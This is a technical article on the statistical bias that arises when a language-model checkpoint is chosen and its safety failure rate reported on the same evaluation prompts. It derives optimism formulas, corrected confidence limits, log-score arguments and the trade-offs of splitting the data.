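# Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its safety on the same evaluation set: how large the bias is and how to split the data

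## One evaluation set used for two jobs

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, in many small steps. During training, the software saves copies of the weights. Each copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a complete, working version of the model at that point in training. Before release, the developer runs one or more checkpoints on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In a safety evaluation, the prompts might be requests for help with a crime, and an answer that gives the help counts as a failure. The failure rate is the share of prompts on which the model behaves unsafely.

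The developer can use those failure rates to choose which checkpoint to keep, and can publish the chosen checkpoint's rate as a measure of its safety. If the developer uses the same prompts for both, the published rate is too low on average. The size of this bias depends on how many checkpoints the developer compares, how many prompts it has, and how similarly the checkpoints behave.

### Many checkpoints, one release

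Developers routinely save checkpoints in case a training run crashes, which lets them ask whether an earlier copy is better than the last. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied this choice in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. Across 75 runs, the median gap in measured accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points. That gap includes both real differences and noise, and they warn that noise may account for part of the best-scoring checkpoint's lead. Other projects have many more candidates. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every step of its reinforcement-learning stage.

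Developers usually describe a good evaluation set as "held-out", which means only that nobody trained the model on those prompts. Somebody may still have looked at the scores on them before deciding which model to ship.

Suppose five checkpoints are equally safe, and each would fail on 10% of all prompts of some kind. The developer tests them on the same 100 prompts. Because the sample is small and the checkpoints fail on somewhat different prompts, their failure counts will vary. Counts of 12, 9, 10, 6 and 13 would be unsurprising. The developer keeps the fourth checkpoint and accurately reports its measured failure rate of 6%. But on a fresh batch of prompts, it will fail about 10% of the time, like the other four. If the developer had chosen it before the test, a lucky count of 6 would have been about as likely as an unlucky 14. Choosing after the test favors checkpoints with lucky counts,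 so the published failure rate tends to be too low.

Optimism is how much safer the reported figure is, on average, than the chosen checkpoint's true figure on new prompts of the same kind. Statisticians see the same bias when they choose among statistical models. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, define it as the chosen model's estimated score minus its true score. They stress that the winner's estimate can be biased even when each candidate's estimate is almost unbiased. They also say that the bias is often negligible, for instance when there are few candidates or when one is much better than the rest.

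In the example, keeping the fourth checkpoint does no harm because all five are equally safe, but the developer's report is wrong. A poor choice and an inaccurate report are separate problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

### Training on the prompts, choosing by them, steering by them

The word "contamination" fits best when test prompts or their answers end up in the training data, though people tend to use it for every misuse of test data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of the narrower sense in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results). On a question from a mathematics competition, the model's working ended with the sum of 27,903 and 32,768, which is 60,671, yet the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization, and found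 that its filters had missed reworded questions and official solutions.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the evaluation prompts leaves no such trace. The five checkpoints above would have the same weights without the test. The test affects only which checkpoint is released and which score is reported with it, so no filter on the training data can detect the selection.

Adaptive reuse means using earlier scores on a set to decide what to train or test next, and then scoring on that set again. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic reported that the model had got worse at handling users' talk of suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its claude.ai service. Safety tests are meant to find such weaknesses so that someone can fix them. But if a developer uses the result to steer the training of its next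 model, and then tests that model on the same prompts, the new score partly reflects the effort spent on them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in searching for a good prompt or program around a fixed model, where the test items become part of the search as well as a way to measure its result. Adaptive reuse is harder to quantify than plain checkpoint choice, where one can count the candidates, because after several rounds it is unclear what to count.

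### Ways to spend the prompts

Full reuse means choosing the checkpoint and reporting its score on the same full set of prompts. In a split analysis, the developer divides the prompts beforehand into a selection set, used only to choose the checkpoint, and a reporting set, used only to measure the chosen one. This keeps selection luck out of the reported score but leaves fewer prompts for each job. In a pooled report, the developer chooses on the selection set and reports the score on both sets combined, which uses more prompts for reporting but keeps some of the selection luck.

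Papers handle this differently. The selection set in *PragReST* consists of freshly generated questions and shares no items with the test benchmarks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a study of classifiers that screen for unsafe text, used test scores to pick the checkpoint it reported, and an appendix checks whether this mattered. Across six tasks, the checkpoint with the best test score beat the one that separate validation data would have picked by at most 0.019 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) chooses checkpoints by repeatedly splitting 100 prompts in half, reports the score on all 100, and shows that the score on the unused halves differs by no more than 0.003. Small gaps on these tasks don't show that the bias would also be small on a safety test with twenty near-identical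 candidates and a handful of failures.

### Which number is the report supposed to estimate?

Someone about to use a released model needs that checkpoint's true failure rate, while someone deciding how a laboratory should choose checkpoints needs the average true failure rate of the checkpoints a procedure would pick. Suppose two checkpoints have true failure rates of 4% and 6%, and a laboratory using a noisy test picks the better one four times in five. The procedure's average is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 6% = 4.4%, but the released checkpoint's rate is either 4% or 6%.

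Let D be the set of evaluation prompts, c(D) the checkpoint the developer picks after seeing them, and f(c) the failure rate of checkpoint c on new prompts. The released checkpoint's true failure rate is f(c(D)) for the D the developer had. The procedure's failure rate is the average of f(c(D)) over all the sets the developer might have had. Zhang and colleagues treat this average as the quantity to estimate, and contrast it with the winning candidate's score on the observed sample. Full reuse publishes that score, which is not a proper estimate of either the released checkpoint's rate or the procedure's average.

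Statisticians have long distinguished the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand from the average error over all the training sets one might have drawn, as Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) do in *Cross-validation*. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) explains that this evaluates the training procedure more than the particular model it produced. The optimism from reusing an evaluation set is also an average. Using the full set both to choose a checkpoint and to report its safety makes a flattering figure more likely, but a single report can still be too pessimistic.

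### Scoring a published failure rate

A developer that reports a 2% failure rate is in effect forecasting a 2% chance that the next prompt of this kind will get an unsafe answer. Comparing ways of producing such forecasts requires a penalty for inaccuracy. One such penalty is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for what happened, so lower is better. Faraway (2018), in *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, uses it to compare split and full-data analysis, and credits it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also treat lower scores as better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, drop the minus sign and treat the score as a reward, so higher is better.

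For a forecast failure probability p, the score is −ln p if the model fails on the prompt and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. If a checkpoint's true failure rate is 5% but its developer publishes 2%, each safe answer scores 0.020 and each failure scores 3.912. The long-run average is 0.95 × 0.020 + 0.05 × 3.912, or about 0.215. Publishing the true rate of 5% would average 0.199.

| Published failure rate | Score on a safe answer | Score on a failure | Average if the true rate is 5% |
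|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.240 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 3.912 | 0.215 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.215 |

If the true rate is q, a forecast of p has an average score of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the average is at its minimum. The honest figure therefore always has the lowest average. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The log score is strictly proper, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to report a different probability from the one they believe.

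Plausible alternatives fail this test. Suppose the forecaster's score were the probability it gave to what happened, with higher being better. With a true rate of 5%, an honest report averages 0.905 and a report of 0% averages 0.95, so the rule rewards developers for claiming perfect safety.

Under the log score, a forecast of zero risk receives an infinite penalty at the first failure, as the first row of the table shows, and no number of safe answers can bring the average back down. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defends this severe penalty for cases where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. It matters for safety because a model that answers millions of prompts a day can fail many times even at a low failure rate. The Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and a 1 or 0 for what happened, is also strictly proper but much gentler.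 At a true failure rate of 5%, it hardly deters a forecast of zero, which averages 0.05 compared with 0.0475 for the honest forecast.

This harshness matters in practice because an observed failure rate of zero often just reflects a small sample. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 0.5% gets through 100 prompts without a failure about 61% of the time. If the developer then reports a failure rate of zero, it has made an infinitely bad forecast.

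When the published rate of unsafe answers is not close to zero, a large error in that rate can make only a small difference in log score. Faraway suggests reading a difference of 0.1 as a difference of about 10% in predicting the correct result. By that reading, publishing a rate of 2% when the true rate is 5% makes predictions only about 1.6% worse, even though it understates the danger by more than half. The difference is small because 95% of the answers are safe, and both forecasts do well on those.

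### When the bias errs towards caution

Picking the lowest of several noisy failure rates makes a model look safer than it is. But picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates whatever the score measures, so if the test is for a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the model looks more dangerous than it is. Anthropic deliberately used the highest-scoring snapshot for many of its dangerous-capability results on Claude Opus 4.5. It tested many snapshots, including some without safety training, and counted all their scores in its capabilities assessment, "taking a conservative approach".

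So the same statistical error can make a model look more dangerous than it is in one table of a system card and safer than it is in the next, depending on which way chance shifts the score. Overstating the danger also has a downside, since an inflated capability score can bring restrictions that the model did not need, but few people would call such a report misleadingly safe.

### Twenty checkpoints and a thousand prompts

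To compare the remedies, suppose a developer has K = 20 candidate checkpoints and an evaluation set of n = 1,000 prompts. Every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 5% in the common-failure version of this example and 0.5% in the rare-failure version. The developer doesn't know that the candidates are equally safe. It sees twenty different failure counts and is inclined to keep the checkpoint with the lowest. The comparison also depends on ρ, the correlation between two checkpoints' scores on the same prompts. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on many of the same prompts, and the closer ρ is to 1, the less their scores differ by chance.

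On average, a checkpoint fails on 50 of the 1,000 prompts in the common-failure version and on 5 in the rare-failure version. One additional failure therefore raises the reported rate by 2% of its value in the first version and by 20% in the second, and one fewer lowers it by the same amount. If the developer splits the prompts evenly, each half will contain an average of 25 failures in the common-failure version and 2.5 in the rare-failure version. In the rare-failure version, a checkpoint then has about an 8% chance of showing no failures on the 500 reporting prompts, compared with less than 1% on the full 1,000.

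## How much the best checkpoint's score overstates its safety

If all twenty checkpoints in the example have the same true failure rate of 5%, the choice among them affects only the accuracy of the published failure rate. The average error depends on the true failure rate, the number of prompts, the number of checkpoints and the correlation between their scores.

### The lowest of K scores

A checkpoint's measured failure rate varies from one sample of prompts to the next. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true failure rate and n is the number of prompts. With q = 5% and n = 1,000, it is 0.69 percentage points, or about 7 failures. When a checkpoint fails on dozens of prompts, its measured rate roughly follows a normal distribution.

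Let m(K) be the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). By symmetry, the smallest draw averages −m(K). For twenty draws, m(20) = 1.87. If the checkpoints fail independently, the lowest measured rate is on average 1.87 standard errors too low. With a standard error of 0.69 points, that is about 1.3 points, so the developer would typically publish 3.7% for a checkpoint whose true rate is 5%.

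Checkpoints tested on the same prompts also share some of their luck, because an easy batch of prompts flatters all of them. If every pair of checkpoints has correlation ρ, the measured rate of checkpoint k is

q + √(q(1 − q)/n) × (√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × Z_k),

where W is a standard normal draw common to all the checkpoints and Z_k is a separate draw for each one. The common draw moves all twenty rates up or down together, so it has no influence on which is lowest, and it averages zero. Only the separate draws reward the choice. Hence

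optimism = m(K) × √(q(1 − q)/n) × √(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.8, the last factor is 0.45 and the optimism drops from 1.3 points to 0.6.

| Checkpoints (K) | m(K) | Optimism at ρ = 0, in points | Optimism at ρ = 0.8, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.23 | 1.00 |

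The first few checkpoints add most of the bias. Going from 20 checkpoints to 1,000 doesn't even double it, so comparing fewer checkpoints helps little unless the developer cuts the number drastically. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that this rate holds for any pattern of correlation among the checkpoints, as long as the leading ones are truly tied.

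The common draw makes the report inaccurate without biasing it. At ρ = 0.8, it is large enough to push the winner's published rate above its true rate a little under one time in five, which almost never happens at ρ = 0.

Real checkpoints will not all be equally correlated. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) covers this general case. The bias has the same form, with the average maximum of K suitably correlated normal draws replacing m(K)√(1 − ρ). The paper also breaks the bias down by prompt. After each prompt, a developer could commit to the current leader or wait for one more result and then pick. The selection premium is the average gain in apparent score from waiting, and the bias in the winner's total score is the sum of these premiums. This bias grows with the square root of the number of prompts, so the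 first quarter of the prompts produces half of it. In the independent case, the winner's failure count ends up about 13 too low. If the developer stopped after 250 prompts, the count for the winner at that point would already be about 6 too low.

### How alike two checkpoints are

When scores are pass-or-fail and two checkpoints have the same low failure rate, ρ is close to the fraction of one checkpoint's failures that the other shares. For example, if each fails on 5% of prompts and ρ = 0.8, each also fails on 81% of the prompts the other fails on.

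A developer can also calculate the optimism without estimating ρ, by using the existing evaluation results to count how often two checkpoints disagree. Let d be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two fails. For equally safe checkpoints, d = 2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), so the optimism is m(K) × √(d/(2n)). In the example with ρ = 0.8, two checkpoints disagree on about 19 of the 1,000 prompts.

Checkpoints' scores are almost certainly positively correlated. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), correlation is likely even between unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that when models are perfectly correlated, the noise in the difference between their scores can vanish. In that case, choosing the checkpoint with the best score would not bias that score upward.

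Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured the similarity of 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. Those models came from different teams and had different designs, whereas checkpoints from one training run share most of their history and should usually be more alike. However, if the model samples its answers at random, as chatbots normally do, even one checkpoint tested twice will get different results on some prompts. That randomness lowers ρ and gives luck more influence over which checkpoint scores best.

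### When one checkpoint really is safer

For a given amount of noise, the bias is largest when the checkpoints are equally safe, as assumed so far. A checkpoint that is much safer than the rest will win with or without luck, so its score will be almost unbiased. When the gaps are smaller, the winner needs some luck, but its luck can't exceed the greatest luck among all K checkpoints, which determines the bias when they are equally safe.

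For two checkpoints, let Δ be the gap between their true rates and τ the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between their measured rates. If both have equally large, normally distributed errors, the optimism is exactly τ times the height of the standard normal curve at Δ/τ. It is greatest when Δ = 0 and falls to 14% of that maximum when Δ = 2τ.

For the two checkpoints with true rates of 4% and 6%, a test that picks the better one four times in five has a τ of about 2.4 points. The optimism is then 0.67 points, compared with 0.95 if the checkpoints had equal true rates. The chosen checkpoint's true rate averages 4.4%, so the published figure averages about 3.7%.

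The error is smaller, about 0.3 points, when the published 3.7% is compared with the better checkpoint's 4% instead of the chosen checkpoint's rate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of randomized experiments, separates these two errors. The error measured against the chosen option equals the error measured against the best option plus the regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. Here the error against the best checkpoint is 0.27 points and the regret averages 0.4, so the error against the chosen checkpoint is 0.67. Users get the checkpoint that the developer chose, so the larger error is the relevant one for a safety report. The theorem of de la Pena and colleagues that unequal models reduce the bias applies to the smaller error.

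Correlated scores and real differences between checkpoints can together remove most of the bias. Xu and colleagues simulated leaderboards modelled on a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries scored on 500 software-engineering tasks. The simulation gave each entry its own ability and each task a difficulty common to all entries. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. For 173 equally good, independent entries with success rates near 79%, the formula gives nearly 5 points, so its result at ρ = 0 is best read as an upper limit on the bias.

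### Rare failures

When q is small, the optimism as a fraction of the true failure rate is about m(K) × √(1 − ρ) divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. The number of prompts matters only because it changes the expected number of failures. With twenty independent checkpoints and 50 expected failures, the reported failure rate is about a quarter too low. With 5 expected failures, the formula gives 83%.

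At such low counts the normal curve is a poor approximation, because a count can't fall below zero. The exact average of the lowest count is the probability that all twenty checkpoints fail at least once, plus the probability that all fail at least twice, and so on. For a true rate of 0.5% and 1,000 prompts, these probabilities are 0.875, 0.441, 0.071 and 0.002, with the rest negligible, so the lowest count averages 1.4 failures. The developer would on average publish a failure rate of 0.14%, less than a third of the true 0.5%.

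This error is 0.36 percentage points, smaller than the 1.3 points in the common-failure version. It is still seriously misleading, because someone who expects 1,400 failures in a million prompts would get 5,000.

The best of the twenty checkpoints also has a one in eight chance of showing no failures, compared with about one in 150 for a checkpoint that the developer fixed in advance. Choosing the best of twenty therefore makes a published failure rate of zero about nineteen times as likely. A published rate of zero receives an infinite log score penalty at the first failure.

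Similarity between checkpoints reduces the bias here too. At ρ = 0.8, the normal formula gives an optimism of about 1.9 failures when 5 are expected, though it is only a rough guide at such low counts. With twenty independent checkpoints, a developer would need about 350 expected failures to keep the understatement to a tenth of the true rate. At a failure rate of 0.5%, that requires 70,000 prompts. If ρ were 0.8, the developer would still need about 14,000 prompts.

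### Confidence limits for a chosen checkpoint

A developer that sees no failures should report an upper limit along with the zero. A 95% upper limit is the highest true failure rate at which a result this good would still occur 5% of the time. For zero failures in 1,000 prompts, the limit is 0.30%, found by solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 for p. This limit is valid for a checkpoint chosen before the test.

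The standard upper limit on a checkpoint's failure rate should fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time, but it does so far more often for the best of twenty checkpoints. In the rare-failure example with independent checkpoints, the limit is below the true 0.5% whenever the best checkpoint has no failures or only one, which happens 56% of the time. In the common-failure version, the best checkpoint typically has 37 failures, which gives an upper limit of 4.8%, still below the true 5%.

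The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. Each of the twenty checkpoints gets a limit that is too low at most 0.25% of the time. The chance that any of the twenty limits is too low is then at most 5%, so the winner's limit is valid at the 95% level however the developer picked the winner. For a winner with no failures on 1,000 prompts, solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.0025 gives a limit of 0.60%, twice the standard one. A separate reporting set of 500 prompts without failures would give the same limit. For the winner with 37 failures, the corrected limit is 5.7%.

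The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates. With no failures, the limit for K checkpoints and n test items is roughly ln(K/0.05)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 20 checkpoints to 400 raises it only from 0.6% to 0.9%. The limit is valid however correlated the checkpoints are, but it is higher than necessary when they are very similar. If all 20 gave identical answers, the developer would in effect have tested one checkpoint, and the correct limit would be 0.3%.

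Berman and colleagues discuss sharper intervals that account for the chosen option having won, but these can become infinitely long when the leading options are nearly tied. A hybrid method caps the length with a wider interval that is valid for all the options at once, but it was more cautious than necessary in their simulations. Those simulations also used normally distributed outcomes, which are very different from three failures in a thousand prompts. For rare failures, exact binomial limits with the Bonferroni correction are easier to defend.

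### Why the bounds grow slowly with K

Hoeffding's inequality covers any failure rate without a normal approximation. For a checkpoint fixed in advance, the chance that its measured rate falls at least ε below its true rate is at most exp(−2nε²). With K checkpoints, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most K times as large, by the same addition as in the Bonferroni correction, which mathematicians call a union bound. Setting K × exp(−2nε²) equal to 5% gives

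ε = √(ln(K/0.05)/(2n)).

With 1,000 prompts, ε is 3.9 points for one checkpoint, 5.5 points for twenty and 8.0 points for 20,000. Going from twenty checkpoints to 20,000 widens the margin by less than half, because a slightly wider margin makes each checkpoint's error many times less likely to exceed it and so can cover many more checkpoints.

Hoeffding's inequality is far too loose for a safety report, because it allows for the noisiest possible case, a failure rate near 50%. If the best of twenty checkpoints has zero failures in 1,000 prompts, the inequality gives an upper limit of 5.5% on its failure rate, nine times the exact limit. It is useful for showing how the error scales.

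The union bound is also much looser than necessary when models err on the same items. Mania and colleagues calculated how many classifiers one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every measured accuracy within one percentage point of the truth with 95% probability. For models about 76% accurate, the ordinary union bound gave a limit of 257,397. A version that accounted for the models' measured similarity gave a limit about four times as high.

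All of this assumes that nobody used the test scores to decide which candidates to create. Checkpoints saved on a fixed schedule meet that condition if the developer finished training before looking at the scores. If each candidate depends on earlier scores, Mania and colleagues note that the bias can grow as fast as √(K/n), without the logarithm that otherwise keeps the bound small. They also report that popular image benchmarks have shown much less bias than this worst case.

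### Choice and assessment

Statisticians knew long before checkpoints existed that a method looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, cites a 1931 educational study that split its sample at random to see how much a correlation would shrink on new cases. He also describes a cautious statistician who sets aside part of the data unseen and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". Stone thought the word "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it" and preferred "assessment".

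Stone's contribution was to combine choosing by cross-validation and assessing that choice by cross-validation in one procedure. To assess a choice, one leaves out an item, repeats the whole choice without it, and then scores the result on that item. If the choice also relies on leaving items out, the procedure has to leave out two at a time, which Stone called a "two-deep" analysis. Later statisticians call this nested cross-validation or the "double-cross", although Stone used "double-cross" for a way of choosing in two stages.

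Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of skipping the second level. They trained a classifier with two adjustable settings on thirteen standard datasets. The biased procedure tuned the settings once on all the data and then estimated the error by cross-validation, while the fair one tuned them again within each round of cross-validation. The biased procedure gave a lower error on all thirteen datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On a dataset of thyroid patients, it gave an error of 3.7% instead of 4.3%, which understates the error by about an eighth. They also call the lowest error on a validation set "strongly biased" and rule it out as a measure of performance.

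They found that noise can lead to choosing a worse model, as well as biasing the reported score. Giving the classifier a separate setting for each of the thirteen inputs in a heart-disease dataset improved the score used for tuning from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), but raised the error on new cases from 16.7% to 22.8%. These magnitudes don't carry over to a choice among twenty saved checkpoints, because a search over continuous settings can fit chance patterns more closely.

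Another of their experiments is more relevant to comparing developers. They varied the noise in the tuning step and compared a fair evaluation with a popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five versions of a dataset and then uses the median settings for every version, including those five. The shortcut overstated the performance of the noisiest tuning procedures most, which hid how badly they performed. By the same logic, if two laboratories publish the scores of their best-scoring checkpoints, the score from the smaller or noisier test set tends to be overstated more.

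### Choosing on the log score

A developer may choose by log score instead of failure counts, for instance when comparing versions of a safety classifier by the probabilities they give to the correct labels. McLatchie and Vehtari study selection on this kind of score, but they sum the log predicted probabilities without the minus sign used here, so a higher total is better. With the minus sign, their selection-induced bias is the winner's true log score minus its estimated one, which is still positive on average.

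They call the bias negligible when it is small compared with the standard error of the score. For tied checkpoints, the ratio of bias to standard error is m(K) × √(1 − ρ). With twenty checkpoints, this is 1.87 if they are independent and 0.84 if ρ = 0.8. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of prompts, because a larger evaluation set shrinks the bias and the standard error by the same factor.

McLatchie and Vehtari's method estimates the bias from the candidates' scores alone. One of its two ingredients is an approximation to m(K) by the statistician Gunnar Blom. The approximation is the point that a standard normal draw falls below with probability (K − α)/(K − 2α + 1). McLatchie and Vehtari set α to 0.5 to be safe, which gives 1.96 for twenty candidates, about 5% above the exact 1.87.

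The calculation also needs the spread of scores that chance alone would produce. To estimate this spread, they take each candidate's lead over a baseline model, keep only the better half of the candidates, and calculate the root-mean-square distance of their leads from the median. This amounts to fitting half of a normal curve. They ignore the worse half because the distribution is somewhat lopsided and only its better side affects the maximum. Multiplying the spread by Blom's figure gives the lead that the best of K equally good candidates would have on average.

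The calculation also works on the earlier five checkpoints, which had 12, 9, 10, 6 and 13 failures on 100 prompts. The median is 10, and the better half is 10, 9 and 6. Their squared distances from the median add up to 17. Multiplying by 2/5 and taking the square root gives a spread of 2.6 failures. Blom's figure for five candidates is 1.28, so the winner's expected lead from luck is 3.3 failures. This is close to the 3.5 that the formula gives for five independent checkpoints with a true rate of 10%. Adding 3.3 to the winner's 6 failures gives 9.3, which is much closer to the true 10.

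McLatchie and Vehtari would not make that correction, however. They treat candidates as equivalent only if the best one's lead over the median is below the lead expected from luck alone, and the lead of 4 here is above it. That threshold is too low for this purpose. If twenty independent candidates are truly tied and the spread is known, each stays below the threshold with probability 97.5%, so all twenty do so only 60% of the time. In the other 40%, a lucky lead counts as a real advantage and the winner's score goes uncorrected. McLatchie and Vehtari acknowledge that a softer threshold might work better.

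### What their simulations found

McLatchie and Vehtari tested the idea on artificial datasets of n = 100 points. The baseline model predicted a constant, and each rival added one of up to 99 predictors, of which at most one had a real effect. The bias was negligible when they compared K = 2 models. When K = 100, the bias made the choice unsafe until the real predictor's coefficient exceeded about 0.3, which corresponds to explaining roughly 9% of the variation in the outcome.

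They then removed the real effect, so that no rival was better than the baseline, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each K. The best rival's average lead closely matched their formula. It rose quickly up to about ten candidates and slowly after that. In the version with a real predictor, the winner's score was badly inflated when K was large, but the winner was hardly worse than the best available model.

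The method includes a check on its assumptions. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard description of extreme values, to the candidates with the largest leads. If the fitted shape suggests that the variance is infinite, the half-normal estimate is unreliable, and the recommended alternatives are nested cross-validation and the bootstrap, which estimates the bias by resampling the data. The check needs at least ten candidates and doesn't detect correlation between them. It matters more for log scores than for failure counts, since one confident mistake can dominate a log score.

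The bias accumulates when a developer makes several choices in a row. McLatchie and Vehtari study forward search, which starts from a simple model, adds whichever predictor improves the score most, and repeats. Each step chooses partly on luck, and the next step builds on that choice. A laboratory does much the same if it uses one evaluation set to pick a data mixture, then a learning rate, then a checkpoint. Suppose each of three rounds offers twenty small variations on the current leader, and each variation's score includes new, independent luck of the same typical size. The luck of each round's winner averages 1.87 times that size, so the total over three rounds is 3 × 1.87 = 5.6 times. A single choice among sixty such variations would add only 2.3 times that size.

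In their simulated searches, with 100 predictors of which 15 mattered, the bias became negligible once there were about four times as many data points as predictors. When the numbers were equal, their correction removed only part of the bias. For forward search, they multiply the estimated lucky lead by 1.5 because a fitted model's cross-validated score and its true performance tend to deviate in opposite directions. They took the size of this effect from a single published example. A saved checkpoint's weights are fixed and don't depend on the evaluation prompts, so its true score can't vary with them, and the factor of 1.5 isn't justified.

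### Checkpoints from one run are not independent

McLatchie and Vehtari assume that the candidates' scores are independent draws from one distribution, and they name correlated predictions as a limitation. If all pairs of checkpoints are equally correlated, this assumption causes little error. The luck that the checkpoints share shifts every score by the same amount, so the spread around the median reflects only their separate luck and already includes the factor √(1 − ρ).

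Correlations within a training run are unlikely to be so even. Neighbouring checkpoints differ by a few updates and may give nearly identical answers, while the first and last may differ a great deal. Suppose twenty checkpoints fall into four groups of five, with identical answers within each group and independent answers between groups. The developer is then choosing among four candidates, so using Blom's formula with K = 20 would nearly double the correction, because m(20) is 1.87 and m(4) is 1.03. The estimated spread would also be unreliable, because it would rest on only four distinct scores. In their own simulations, McLatchie and Vehtari found the opposite error, a slight underestimate of the bias when candidates made more similar predictions.

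Checkpoints usually differ in real safety too. If later checkpoints are steadily safer, the spread of scores reflects real progress as well as noise, so a method that treats the whole spread as noise will correct too much. Using only the better half of the checkpoints reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A developer that has kept every checkpoint's result on every prompt does not need to assume independence. It can estimate the correlations between checkpoints from those results, use them to simulate many sets of correlated normal scores, and average the maximum of each set, as the general result of de la Pena and colleagues allows. For tied checkpoints with plenty of failures, this gives the optimism directly. If there are only a handful of failures, the checkpoints disagree too rarely for the developer to estimate the correlations reliably, and the corrected upper limit is safer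 to publish.

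## Faraway's comparison of split and full-data analysis

Splitting an evaluation set removes selection luck from the reported score but leaves fewer examples for choosing a checkpoint and for scoring it. Statisticians face a similar trade-off when they build a model to predict new data. They first select the model's form, such as which variables to include, and then estimate its parameters, such as the weight on each variable. A checkpoint's failure rate is likewise a parameter estimated after selection. Faraway's *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, the main study of this trade-off, compares using all the data for both steps with selecting on one part and estimating on the other.

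Faraway judges each approach by the log score of its predictions for new observations. For a continuous outcome, such as a price, this is the log of the height of the forecast's probability curve at the observed value. The score penalizes overstated certainty. Suppose an outcome varies normally around a known mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster states a standard deviation of s. The average score is then worse by ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2 than if the forecaster had stated 1. Stating twice the true spread makes the score 0.32 worse, while stating half of it makes the score 0.81 worse, and the gap grows without limit as s approaches zero. If only the closeness of the predictions matters and not their stated uncertainty, Faraway would normally use all the data for both steps.

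### Three costs of not knowing the model

Faraway breaks the average score down into the best achievable score and three costs. Let Z be the sample, M the model that the analyst selects, and M* the model that the same procedure would select with unlimited data. Let g(data, model) be the average log score on new observations when the analyst estimates the model's parameters from those data. Write ∞ for unlimited data, and F for a fresh sample that had no influence on the selection but is as large as the one behind the estimates. Then, averaging over the samples the analyst might have had,

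g(Z, M) = g(∞, M*) + [g(∞, M) − g(∞, M*)] + [g(F, M) − g(∞, M)] + [g(Z, M) − g(F, M)].

The three brackets are the selection cost, the estimation cost and the reuse cost. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. It is useful because only one thing changes within each bracket: which model the analyst uses, how much data the estimates use, or whether those data also influenced the selection.

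Splitting leaves less data for selection, so the analyst picks an inferior model more often. This matters little when several candidates are nearly as good as the best, and most when there is only one good model and it is hard to find. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues, 2016) studies a case of the second kind, with 1,000 candidates of which only one has an average above zero. Suppose that average is 0.4 and the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who picks the candidate with the highest measured average finds the right one about 76% of the time with 100 observations, but only about 35% of the time with 50.

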